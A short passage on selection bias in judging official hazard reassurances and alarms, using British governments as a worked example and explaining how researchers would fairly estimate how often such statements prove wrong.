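These cases appear here because the official reassurances or alarms were wrong, so they cannot show how often such statements are wrong. Suppose British governments reassure people about 1,000 hazards. A writer looking for a failed reassurance would find one whether the governments were wrong once or 300 times. One famous failure is almost equally likely in either case, so by the test used for dismissals it is almost no evidence of which is true.

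To estimate the rates in the worked example, researchers would need to list every official judgement about some class of hazards, including the easily forgotten reassurances that proved correct, and check how each one turned out. They would have to choose the class before looking at the results, because food scares, epidemics and new technologies could each give a different rate. They would also have to score probabilities fairly. If officials warned of ten separate dangers, giving each a 10% chance, and only one occurred, nine warnings would look like false alarms even though the officials had judged the odds about right.
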